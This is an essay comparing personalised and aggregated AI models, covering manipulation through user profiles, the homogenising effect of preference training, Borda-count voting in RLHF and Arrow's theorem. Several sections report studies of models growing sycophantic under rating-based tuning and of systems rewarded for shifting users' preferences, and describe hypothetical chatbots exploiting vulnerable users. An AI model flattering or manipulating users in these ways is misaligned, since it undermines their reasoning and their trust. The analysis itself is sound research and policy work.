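# Personalised AI, manipulation and the homogenising effect of shared models

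## The claim, the reply, and the two kinds of model

A personalised AI model is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, whose answers depend on information about the individual user. Most chatbots began with an aggregated model, which developers trained on the pooled preferences of many people and gave the same default behaviour for every user. Critics of personalisation worry that a model with detailed information about its user can manipulate them, which roughly means influencing them in ways that bypass or undermine their reasoning. Defenders reply that an aggregated model also influences people, by drawing a billion of them toward the same answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, contrasts the two positions.

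Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether to borrow $8,000 to clear their credit cards. The first has the memory feature switched off and gets sound, general advice to compare interest rates, look out for fees and draw up a budget first. The second has used the chatbot for a year and linked her bank accounts. Some weeks ago, she told it that she still owes her parents money and sleeps badly over it. The model can check the monthly repayment against her income and tell her that she can't afford it. It could also bring up her parents just as she hesitates, and a company that earned commission on loans would profit if it did.

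The borrowers are imaginary, but products already handle this sort of information. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that users in the United States could connect their accounts, which lets ChatGPT read balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but not move money. OpenAI gives a loan from one's parents as an example of a detail worth storing as a "financial memory". The announcement also compares two answers to a request for a plan to save a little more. Without the user's data, ChatGPT suggested fewer takeaways and a look at forgotten subscriptions. With the data, it started from a $110,000 salary and about $1,620 spent on dining since February, and proposed a cap of $450 a month.

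It is not obvious which borrower is better off. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and money, including debt management, and had another model rate their safety on a seven-point scale. The answers were rated safe (5) for a generic user, but the same answers were rated somewhat unsafe (3) when the rating model was given the profile of a highly vulnerable person. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question helped, but a gap of about one point remained. No human experts checked the ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though its direction held for all three models in both domains. A model can also use personal information badly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was asked to define a finance term and brought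 up the user's inheritance, the death of a grandparent and the user's anxiety. The reply was clumsy and intrusive rather than manipulative, but the same details could be used to manipulate the user.

### How a model comes to treat everyone alike

The single default is a product of preference training, the stage at which developers turn a system that merely continues text into one that gives answers people like. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the work goes roughly like this:

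1. Raters see a prompt *x* with two candidate answers and pick the better one. Developers collect many thousands of such choices.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a function *r(x, y)* that gives answer *y* a score. They adjust it until the scores predict the choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers *y₁* to *y₂* is σ(*r(x, y₁)* − *r(x, y₂)*), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
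3. They train the language model to produce answers that score high, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began.

Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains the model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. It usually pools those choices in the same way.

What matters here is that *r* takes a prompt and an answer and nothing else. There is no place in it for the person asking, so when two raters disagree the function can only treat their disagreement as noise. In an example from Gârbacea, 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% want careful caveats. Training on the average favours directness, and it does so for everyone, including the two in five who wanted something else. (The prompt does carry a little information about its author. People who ask tax questions may want a different manner from people who ask for poems, and a pooled model can pick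 that up.)

The average is also taken over rather few people. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) described a "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one early OpenAI dataset, the five busiest contractors supplied half the judgements, and in one of Anthropic's, about 20 workers supplied 80%. They concluded that aggregated models were already personalised, but haphazardly, and to the tastes of the hired raters instead of the users. The figures come from the first generation of these systems, but the observation makes it harder to treat the aggregated model as neutral.

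### Ways to make a model personal

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far, *p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎)*. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) define personalisation as adding a term for the user, *Uᵢ*, which gives *p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ)*. Personalisation methods differ in how they include *Uᵢ* in the calculation.

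The cheapest way to personalise a model is to place a text about the user (instructions they gave, saved notes, a summary of who they are) ahead of the conversation, so that the model reads it along with the question. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most deployed products work this way. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory in 2024 was a list of notes that the model wrote mostly when the user told it to remember something. Since 2025, a background process has read through past chats and composed the profile by itself.

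Retrieval is a similar method. The system searches a store of old chats, files or emails for passages relevant to the current question and adds only those to the prompt. ChatGPT combines retrieval with a standing profile, and OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Users can open a summary of what the system holds, but according to the page, it may leave things out.

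Per-user fine-tuning changes the model's numerical parameters rather than the text it reads. Keeping a full copy of the model for each person would cost too much, so researchers train a small add-on for each user. This is either an adapter, which is a thin layer of extra weights, or a learned code placed before every prompt. In the PRISM-X study, the code takes up the space of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and training forms it by mixing components that all users share.

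One can also personalise the scoring. A user-specific reward model has the form *r(x, y, u)*, often with a part shared by all users and a part specific to each. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) personalises by group, judging each answer against the reward history of people with similar preferences so that training does not neglect a minority's preferences in favour of the majority's.

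The choice of method affects how far users can check what a system has stored about them. A user can read and correct a paragraph of text, but nobody can read a learned code. For this reason, Gârbacea, who favours personalisation, asks developers to use preference models that people can inspect.

The size of the benefit from personalisation is less clear than advocates suggest. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on the LaMP benchmark. In the PRISM-X experiment, 530 people from 52 countries rated chatbot answers in 2023. Two years later, each of them talked to four versions of an open model from Meta without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the version tuned to their own earlier ratings 5.8 points above the untuned one, and the version tuned to everybody's pooled ratings 4.3 points above it. Tuning to the individual rather than the group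 therefore added about 1.5 points. The version with a profile in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the untuned model, largely because it wrote shorter answers. Answer length also raised the scores of the tuned versions, and it helped the pooled one more than the personal one, so the true benefit of individual tuning may be somewhat larger than 1.5 points. The models were also small by current standards, and old ratings provide much less information about a person than a year of their chats would.

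A side finding from the same experiment is more directly relevant to manipulation. Tuning on ratings made the models more sycophantic (more prone to flattery and agreement) by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants rated sycophantic conversations higher. The comparison included both the pooled and the personal tuned models. So a model can learn to please people at the expense of candour without any information about the individual user.

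### The objection and the reply

Gârbacea states the objection that personalised models are inherently more dangerous than aggregated ones. The objector argues that a detailed user profile gives a model an unprecedented capacity for manipulation, deception and exploitation. On this view, better engineering would not remove that capacity, because it comes from designing the system to learn an individual's psychology. The objector concludes that nobody should build these systems.

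She replies that making everyone use a system fitted to the majority "is also a form of manipulation, operating through homogenization rather than individualization". Homogenisation here means a fall in the variety of what people think, choose or write. Every design influences users, she argues, so the sensible question is how to influence them responsibly. She proposes letting models adapt things like style while keeping facts and safety rules the same for everyone. She calls the risks of personalisation real but manageable, and the downsides of refusing it "certain and ongoing".

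Elsewhere in the paper, Gârbacea grants most of the objection. A model that has learned someone's values, biases and emotional weak points could choose the argument most likely to work on that person, and over a long acquaintance it could shift what they want toward whatever suits its operator. In the reply, Gârbacea disputes only the baseline. If the aggregated model also manipulates people, the objector can't present it as the safe option. That is fair, but both designs might manipulate people and one might still be much worse. The harms of refusing personalisation are also "certain" only if homogenisation is happening on a scale that matters, which would have to be measured.

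Manipulation and homogenisation also do not divide neatly between the two kinds of model. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues listed homogenisation among the risks of personalisation. A personalised model may make a user more like their own past self, or more like the other users whose data it uses to guess that user's tastes. It may also pull them toward the defaults of the underlying technology, which remain however much the model is tailored. An aggregated model can also make a persuasive case, though it makes much the same case to everyone.

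### Where the dispute came from

Both halves of the argument are older than the 2026 paper. The 2024 article by Kirk and colleagues lists both benefits and risks of personalised models. One benefit is avoiding a single set of cultural assumptions. An early OpenAI system, for example, gave priority to Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. The risks include fraud and disinformation that draw on intimate knowledge of the user, and "highly persuasive micro-targeted advertising campaigns". The article does not rank the benefits and risks by likelihood or severity, because too little was known about how companies would personalise their models and how well it would work.

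The phrase about micro-targeting comes from an argument over political advertising that peaked in 2018, when journalists revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used data harvested from Facebook profiles in its work for election campaigns. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) recounts that research on advertising and on recommender systems (the software that picks what a feed shows next) had already raised the idea that a system may shape its users' preferences while appearing to serve them. The analogy with chatbots is imperfect, because a targeted advertisement is usually one of a limited stock of messages, and the advertiser guesses at the recipient from clicks and purchases. A chatbot writes the message on the spot and can answer objections to it, and people tell it about themselves unprompted. These differences suggest that a chatbot could do more with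 a profile than an advertiser could, but they do not show that a chatbot's influence comes from the profile.

The worry about sameness developed mostly separately from the charge of manipulation. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that because these models predict likely continuations of text, their use at scale narrows language, perspective and reasoning. Gârbacea used that worry to answer the charge of manipulation.

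### What would settle it

The exchange runs several questions together, and they call for different evidence.

Controlled experiments can test whether a profile of the user makes a model more persuasive, provided the same model argues the same point with and without the profile, to people assigned at random. Showing that a chatbot persuades better than a leaflet doesn't measure the effect of a profile. In theory, a profile should help only if people differ in what persuades them and the profile predicts those differences. We can't learn much from either theory or experiments about the effect of years of daily use, since experiments rarely last more than a few days or weeks.

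**Do systems use what they know against the user?** Persuasion experiments don't settle this, because a system may have a capacity it doesn't use. The best evidence would be records of deployed products, such as logs, company documents and court filings. Companies hold most of these, so it is hard to know what to conclude when they publish nothing. Researchers therefore also test models on simulated users, where a second model plays a person with a given profile. Such tests can show that a model *will* exploit a weakness under stated conditions, and they are cheap enough to cover thousands of profiles, but they are a poor guide to how a particular human would respond. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, the simulated ratings reproduced the group's overall ordering of the four models almost perfectly. However, the simulator named an individual's favourite correctly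 only 40% of the time when it saw that person's real conversations, and 32% when it had conversations of its own with the models. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

**Does a shared model make people more alike?** Comparisons of texts can show that models' answers resemble one another, or that published writing has grown more uniform since chatbots arrived. They can't easily show that the models caused this uniformity, because fashions and topics change too. Experiments that give only some people an AI model can isolate its effect, but usually on one short task. Both methods can measure similar wording more easily than similar opinions, and it would be a mistake to infer one from the other.

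**If it does, is that a wrong of the same kind as manipulation?** We can't answer this by measurement. Two people could accept every finding about homogenisation and still disagree, because only one of them thinks manipulation requires someone who aims at a result.

The objection supports a ban on building such systems only if they have the persuasive power it claims and there is some reason to think that operators will use that power badly and that rules can't stop them. Gârbacea's reply holds only if shared models make people more alike and this counts as manipulation. If they make people more alike but this isn't manipulation, homogenisation is still a drawback of the aggregated model, possibly a large one, but the charge that both designs manipulate their users fails.

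## In theory: what a user profile adds to a persuader's power

Suppose a company has two messages that argue for the same thing. Message A moves half of its readers by 6 percentage points (pp) on a 0-to-100 opinion scale and the other half by 2 pp. Message B does the reverse. If the company knows nothing about its readers, the average shift is 4 pp whichever message it sends. If it has a profile that shows exactly which half each reader belongs to, it can send everyone the message that moves them more, which raises the average shift by 2 pp, to 6 pp.

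More generally, the gain from a profile is the average effect of the best message for each person minus the average effect of the best single message for all. If *eₘ(i)* is the shift that message *m* produces in person *i*, then

gain = average over *i* of [max over *m* of *eₘ(i)*] − max over *m* of [average over *i* of *eₘ(i)*].

The second term matters as much as the first, because a better generic message shrinks the gain from targeting even when the targeted messages work as well as before.

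Real profiles are also sometimes wrong. If this one is correct for 75% of people, they move by 6 pp and the rest by 2, which averages 5. If a third message, C, moves everyone by 5.5, the company should send C to everyone. Using a profile to choose between A and B would beat C only if the profile were correct for more than 87.5% of people, and even a perfect profile would add just half a point.

### When the gain is large

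A user profile adds a lot to a persuader's power only if people respond differently to the same messages, the profile predicts how, and no generic message works nearly as well as tailored ones.

Differences between people make targeting useful only when there is crossover, meaning that the best message for some people is the worse one for others. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) gives the example of a shop that texts customers either that a sale ends today or that few items are left. In both versions of the example, income affects how well the texts work. In one, sending everyone the better text yields average spending of 26.5, and choosing the text by income yields 26.9. In the other, the same text is better at every income level, so targeting adds nothing.

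They turn this into a formula by assuming that responses to each message follow a bell curve with spread σ, and that one person's responses to the two messages have correlation ρ. If the messages' average effects differ by Δ, a perfect profile gains

*d*·φ(Δ/*d*) − Δ·[1 − Φ(Δ/*d*)], where *d* = σ√(2(1 − ρ)),

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. Take σ = 10 and two messages that are equally good on average. If people's responses to them are unrelated (ρ = 0), the profile gains 5.6. If the same people tend to respond to both (ρ = 0.9), it gains 1.8, and if one message is also better by 5 on average, the gain falls to 0.3. A high correlation seems plausible for persuasion, since an open-minded reader may be open to most arguments and a stubborn one to hardly any.

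Shchetkina and Berman also applied targeting methods to two large American trials of text reminders for flu shots. In relative terms, targeting improved on the best single text by 4% in one trial and 18% in the other. Responses varied more in the second trial, largely because its data included more useful facts about people, such as whether they had previously had flu shots.

Targeting also worked better with more information in *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, which tested messages that encourage people to buy efficient light bulbs. Targeting on the twenty most useful facts about each person beat the best uniform message by 0.04 on a scale of energy intensity. With ten facts, the advantage was 0.01.

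Persuaders put a lot of work into finding a strong generic message. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents. A language model makes it easy to write more messages to choose from, which helps the generic persuader as well as the targeted one. In Shchetkina and Berman's simulations, adding messages sometimes even reduced the gain from targeting, because the best of many messages is hard to beat. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise concludes that a strong generic message written by AI often persuades nearly as well as a personalised one. A chatbot without a stored profile can also learn a good deal about someone from the conversation itself, which further reduces the profile's value.

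### What the average leaves out

In the simple model, an operator uses a profile to choose words, and success is measured by the average shift. The operator could also use the same profile in other ways.

A user profile could pick out the few people who are easy to harm. Suppose a pitch for a bad loan has no effect on 98 people in 100 but raises the other two people's chances of signing by 40 percentage points each. The average effect is 0.8 percentage points, which a trial with a few thousand participants could easily miss. An operator could exploit this only if it knew who those two people were and wanted their money more than it feared their complaints.

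Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) give an example of this in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*. A quarter of a bank's customers overdraw by $2 more than they expect to because they mistime their bills. If the bank can't tell who they are, its most profitable overdraft fee is 50 cents per dollar for everyone, and each careless customer ends up $1 worse off than with no account. If it can tell, it charges them $2 per dollar and the others nothing, and the careless customers lose $4 each. But if the same people overdrew because they valued the convenience, a bank that could identify them would drop their overdraft fee to zero and charge more for the account instead. The reason for a person's behaviour therefore matters a great deal, and a chatbot that hears people's explanations may be better placed to know it than a bank that sees only their transactions. Heidhues and Kőszegi think firms probably do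 discriminate in this way, but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited.

Vote-suppressing advertisements on Facebook in 2016 were linked to a much larger drop in voting among the subgroup they targeted than among viewers on average. The alumni magazine On Wisconsin reports that people who saw them were 1.9% less likely to vote than people who didn't. For the targeted subgroup, the news site PsyPost gives a drop of roughly 14%. The research was observational, so some of these people might have stayed at home anyway.

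A persuader can also gain by choosing when to make an offer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger and arousal change people's patience and their view of risk, and that scarcity draws their attention to urgent needs. People who plan to wait for a larger reward also often change their minds when a smaller one is close at hand. Advertisers already use data firms' predictions to reach users when they are most likely to click and buy, according to *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025). To exploit timing well, an operator must know the user's present state as well as their lasting traits, and must prefer a quick sale to a decision the user will still be happy with next week. If 1% of people accept an offer at most hours but 10% accept it during one vulnerable hour of the day, an experiment that makes the offer at random hours will find an acceptance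 rate of about 1.4%, while an operator that can identify the vulnerable hour and make the offer then will get 10%.

A model could also earn someone's trust and use it later. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic with a chatbot for up to five minutes. Participants found chatbots that shared their opinion more trustworthy and more persuasive, but matching the chatbot's personality to theirs had little or no benefit. An operator that knew a user's opinions could therefore have its model agree with them for months and then recommend a business partner's loan. The operator would have to value that sale above the goodwill it might lose. If 99 conversations in 100 were honest, the assistant would still look helpful on average. The study's conversations were too short to show how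 much trust months of agreement would build.

### Promises that nobody can compare

Some of the harm from targeting is visible only when the messages are compared. *Online Political Microtargeting*, a law-review article first published in 2018 (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2025), describes a politician who tells a voter hostile to immigration that he will curb it and tells a progressive voter that he will fight discrimination against immigrants. Unemployed people hear that benefits will rise, and people who dislike taxes hear that benefits will stop after a year. The politician can make his party look like a different one-issue party to each voter without lying to anyone.

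In *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, Titova (2025) shows mathematically how targeting voters can win an election. Policies lie on a line from −1 to 1, and the status quo is at 0. Left-wing voters would like −0.2, right-wing voters would like 0.4, and a challenger needs both groups to win. Only the challenger knows where his policy lies, and voters think any point on the line is equally likely. If everybody sees the same message, he can't win, because any move from the status quo that pleases one side displeases the other.

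In private, he can tell the left that his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and the right that it is between −0.4 and 0.8, whenever these statements are true. Each range is just attractive enough, on average, for its audience to prefer him to the status quo. Both groups therefore vote for him whenever his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time. When they do, one of the groups is nearly always voting against its own interests. If his policy is 0.1, for instance, the left would have been better off with no change. Polarisation also helps him, since his chances rise to about 34% if the right-wing voters' ideal moves out to 0.5.

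The challenger only has to know which side each voter is on and want to win. Someone who tested either message on its own audience would find a true statement with an ordinary persuasive effect. Titova proposes publishing all the advertisements so that voters share the same information. That would be harder to do with millions of private chatbot conversations.

### When the system changes what people want

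In the cases so far, somebody exploits the user's wants without changing them. But a system can also change what the user wants, a danger that Gârbacea calls "preference laundering".

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why ordinary training could reward a system for changing its user's preferences. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and a system can either show him some or leave him alone. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Over ten rounds, the system earns 800 points if it shows him conspiracy theories every time and none if it leaves him alone. Training it to maximise his ratings as he gives them therefore favours converting him. Judging by his original tastes doesn't fully solve the problem, because if Bob had started out as a believer,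 the system would have reason to keep him one.

According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), this incentive exists only if the content changes the user's opinions and the changed opinions affect the system's score. Designers can keep the changed opinions from affecting the score by basing it on the clicks they would expect from the user's *original* opinions, as long as that forecast doesn't include the effect of the change.

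Unlike the politician who makes private promises, the operator here doesn't have to intend any harm. It only has to reward the system for engagement or satisfaction over a long period and let it learn how people change. A profile helps by showing who can be influenced and by what. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that systems which can influence people easily will often have an incentive to do so, and that they could use many small steps to produce a change that no single step could achieve. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would rise as people like Bob became happy with what they get.

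It is hard to say when such a change is wrong. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools, tools and public health campaigns all shape what people want, some of them deliberately, and that no design that structures people's interactions is neutral. They would ask whether people endorse the change on reflection and whether it left them more or less able to choose for themselves. That standard seems right to me in principle, though applying it would take years of following users.

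### The sceptical case

Much of this may matter little in practice, because persuasion effects are usually small and people have other sources of information. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues argue that voters who see manipulative advertisements still get general political news elsewhere, and that Europe's privacy laws and multi-party systems make microtargeting (choosing messages for people using data about them) harder there than in the United States. Rivals persuade people too. Titova's challenger succeeds because only he can advertise privately, and she notes that the truth tends to come out when candidates are evenly matched and can't lie outright.

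These replies are weaker in some settings. Small effects can decide close elections, and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching the style of political advertisements to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. That figure comes from a simulation based on how persuasive people found the advertisements, not on how they voted. Knowing about the targeting doesn't necessarily protect people either. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that targeted advertisements kept an edge even with pop-up warnings. Rivals also can't answer arguments made in private chats they never see.

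I think the sceptic's best point is that the same knowledge can help people. A model can't steer a gambler away from a casino's offer unless it knows that he gambles. The flu reminders used facts about people to get them vaccinated, and Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that an advertisement about university funding might interest a young person who ignores political news. Removing the profile would end the protection as well as the danger.

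### Who pays the operator

Since a profile can serve either purpose, its use depends largely on how the operator makes money. An operator funded by advertising earns more when users click or buy, whether or not they are glad of it later. One funded by subscriptions loses money when a disappointed user leaves, so it has a reason to be useful, but also a reason to flatter users or make them dependent so that they stay. A political client may need only one decision, on one day. In Titova's model, the challenger gets a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, regardless of what happens to the voters afterwards.

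Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, model when a platform profits from manipulating its users. The platform offers products whose quality users learn only slowly, and some are "glossy", meaning that they look better than they are. With data on many similar users, the platform can tell which products are glossy. If the gloss wears off quickly, AI benefits users, but if it lasts, the platform profits by promoting glossy products of low quality, and users end up worse off. A larger range of products makes this worse because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

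By this reasoning, the danger is greater when people can't easily tell that the advice was bad. Someone who follows a bad recipe can taste the result, but someone who takes out a poor loan may never learn that a cheaper one was available. A subscription would do little to protect that borrower, because she would see no reason to cancel.

Competition may not protect her either. According to the Brookings summary of an earlier version of the work, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, it is unclear whether several competing platforms would manipulate users less than one would, and the answer may depend on whether users realise they could be manipulated. Heidhues and Kőszegi are more pessimistic. In their model, rival banks compete on the account fee that customers notice but leave the overdraft fee unchanged, because customers who don't expect to pay a charge won't switch banks to avoid it.

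## In theory: how averaging preferences narrows answers, and whether that is manipulation

An operator without user profiles can't single out the customer who will never notice a bad loan. It still has to decide what its model tells everybody, and if the model is trained on aggregated preferences, the answer comes from raters who disagree with one another. Preference training works more like an election than like the averaging critics describe, and the voting rule affects which answers win.

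### The voting rule inside preference training

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the reward model has no information about, preference training ranks answers by their Borda count. To calculate this count, each rater ranks all the answers, and an answer earns one point for every answer ranked below it. Dividing an answer's average points per rater by the number of other answers gives its win rate, the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

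Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Once the scores fit the raters' choices as well as possible, every answer *y* satisfies

win rate of *y* = average over *z* of σ(*r(y)* − *r(z)*),

where *z* runs over the candidate answers and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The right-hand side depends on *y* only through its score *r(y)*, and it rises when that score rises. An answer with a higher win rate must therefore have a higher score.

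The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs of answers drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models learn from sparse data and score every answer with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which this restriction leads a model to score the answer that every rater prefers below the alternative. But in a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely. It seems fair to treat the Borda count as a first approximation to what large models learn.

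### Why most people get their second choice

Suppose raters judge three answers to a question on a contested topic, one direct, one neutral and one hedged. They fall into three groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | direct | neutral | hedged |
| 40% | hedged | neutral | direct |
| 15% | neutral | direct | hedged |

If a first place earns 2 points, a second 1 and a third 0, the neutral answer averages 0.45 × 1 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.15 points, the direct answer 1.05 and the hedged answer 0.80. The neutral answer wins, although only 15% of raters put it first.

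The loss comes from giving everyone the same answer, not from how their preferences are counted. Neutral also beats direct by 55% to 45% in a straight vote, and hedged by 60% to 40%. Halpern and colleagues discuss a more complex method, maximal lotteries, which can choose a random mixture of answers when majorities conflict. Here it would also always choose neutral. Neutral is arguably the best single answer, since nobody ranks it last, whereas a direct default would give 40% of people the answer they like least. But a model that knew which group each user belonged to could give everyone their first choice.

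Adding variety without that knowledge doesn't help much. Suppose the model picked one of the three answers at random, with each answer's chance equal to the share of people who put it first. People would get their favourite 38.5% of the time instead of 15%, but they would also get their least favourite 42% of the time instead of never.

### When the count itself goes wrong

The Borda count doesn't always pick the answer a majority prefers. Suppose the developers add a fourth candidate, a blunt answer that goes further than the direct one. The raters who favour direct answers rank blunt second, those who favour neutral rank it third, just above hedged, and those who favour hedged rank it last. Their rankings of the original three haven't changed, so 55% still prefer neutral to direct. But with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place, direct now wins by 2.05 to 1.70. Adding blunt raises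 direct's score more because everybody prefers direct to blunt, while only 55% prefer neutral to blunt.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the same criticism of preference training, with its own example in which adding an irrelevant option reverses the order of two others. According to Halpern and colleagues, near-copies of an existing answer can also change the scores, and language models produce many near-copies. The default therefore depends partly on which answers the developers happened to show their raters.

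It can also depend on whether raters are honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-answer example, if a third of the raters who favour direct answers falsely ranked neutral last, direct would win by 1.05 to 1.00.

Comparisons also omit how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American teenagers apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose that reading about the grant has a value of −1 for the 80% of users who find it a nuisance and 20 for the other 20%. With only two answers, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so mentioning the grant loses four to one, even though its average value is 3.2 per user.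 The researchers prove that no training method can reliably recover this average from such comparisons, because the comparisons don't contain it. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences would give more influence to the people with the most extreme views.

"Averaged preferences" can mean either that the model learns a compromise few people love or that it learns the majority's favourite. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda favours bland candidates over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. That complaint fits the neutral answer well, but not the missing grant.

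### From the best score to the only answer

A reward model only ranks answers. A separate narrowing happens when developers train the language model toward the high scores.

In the three-answer example, the fitted score for neutral is just 0.14 above direct and 0.47 above hedged. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* raised to the power β*r*, where *r* is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model initially gave each answer a third of the time, neutral would rise to 40% with β = 1, 79% with β = 10 and 98% with β = 30. The hedged answer, which two raters in five like best, would fall to 25% with β = 1, under 1% with β = 10 and almost zero with β = 30.

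The penalty for straying from the original model keeps β finite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that without this penalty, training always picks the answer with the highest Borda count, however small its lead. Collecting ratings from a more diverse group doesn't prevent this. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that even methods designed for diverse raters stop being pluralistic if they finally select one of several acceptable answers. Developers could reduce this kind of narrowing without any information about users by optimising less strongly. The model's answers would then be more varied, but they still wouldn't be matched to individual users.

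### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't show

Gârbacea supports her case against aggregation with a famous result in economics. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a common ranking can meet all of the following conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties.
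- If everybody prefers A to B, so does the common ranking.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to preference training and concludes that a rule which produces consistent rankings, respects unanimity and ignores irrelevant options must let a single rater make every decision. The Borda count avoids this by violating the last condition, as in the example of the blunt answer.

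In the three-answer example, no such sacrifice is necessary. The answers lie on a line from hedged through neutral to direct, and each rater likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives a similar example, in which three bears must share one pot of porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm but would rather have it hot than cold. When preferences follow this pattern and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking with the middle voter's favourite at the top, which is warm porridge for the bears and the neutral answer for the raters.

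Real disagreements may not combine into a consistent ranking. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, majority preferences become almost certain to contain a cycle as the number of raters grows, meaning that most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem applies when only a winner is needed, so giving up the full ranking doesn't remove the difficulty.

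Better information about people's preferences helps. If an odd number of people grade each option on a common scale instead of ranking the options, choosing by median grade satisfies suitably adapted versions of all Arrow's conditions. In *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, Maskin (2022) argues that one of those conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, was too strict because it prevents a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel.

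Gârbacea uses Arrow's theorem only as motivation and grants that its formal conditions don't transfer directly to preference training. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, examine the differences. For instance, an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endless answers. Gârbacea concludes from Arrow that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral about values. She is right, but the theorem is hardly needed to show it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by observing that every training objective that combines preferences amounts to a rule for collective decisions. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that a shared default serves people badly, and it can't show that a personalised model would serve them better, because it compares only ways of reaching a common ranking.

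### Three accounts of manipulation

Choosing whose preferences win is a value judgement, but Gârbacea calls imposing the result on everyone "a form of manipulation". Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the charge is stronger under some definitions than others.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Persuasion gives you reasons or incentives to weigh, and coercion leaves you only one acceptable option, but in both cases you know what is going on. A manipulator influences your decision without your noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness such as a bias or a mood. Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the only necessary condition. In their view, targeting a particular person's weaknesses makes manipulation worse, but they allow that someone could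 manipulate a large group in the same way.

Robert Noggle, another philosopher, focuses on the mental state the influence produces in its target. On his account, as Susser and colleagues summarise it, beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means pushing their beliefs, desires or emotions away from these standards. In Noggle's original version, the standards are the manipulator's own, so someone who sincerely passes on a false belief doesn't manipulate anyone. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use his more recent phrase for the result, a "faulty mental state".

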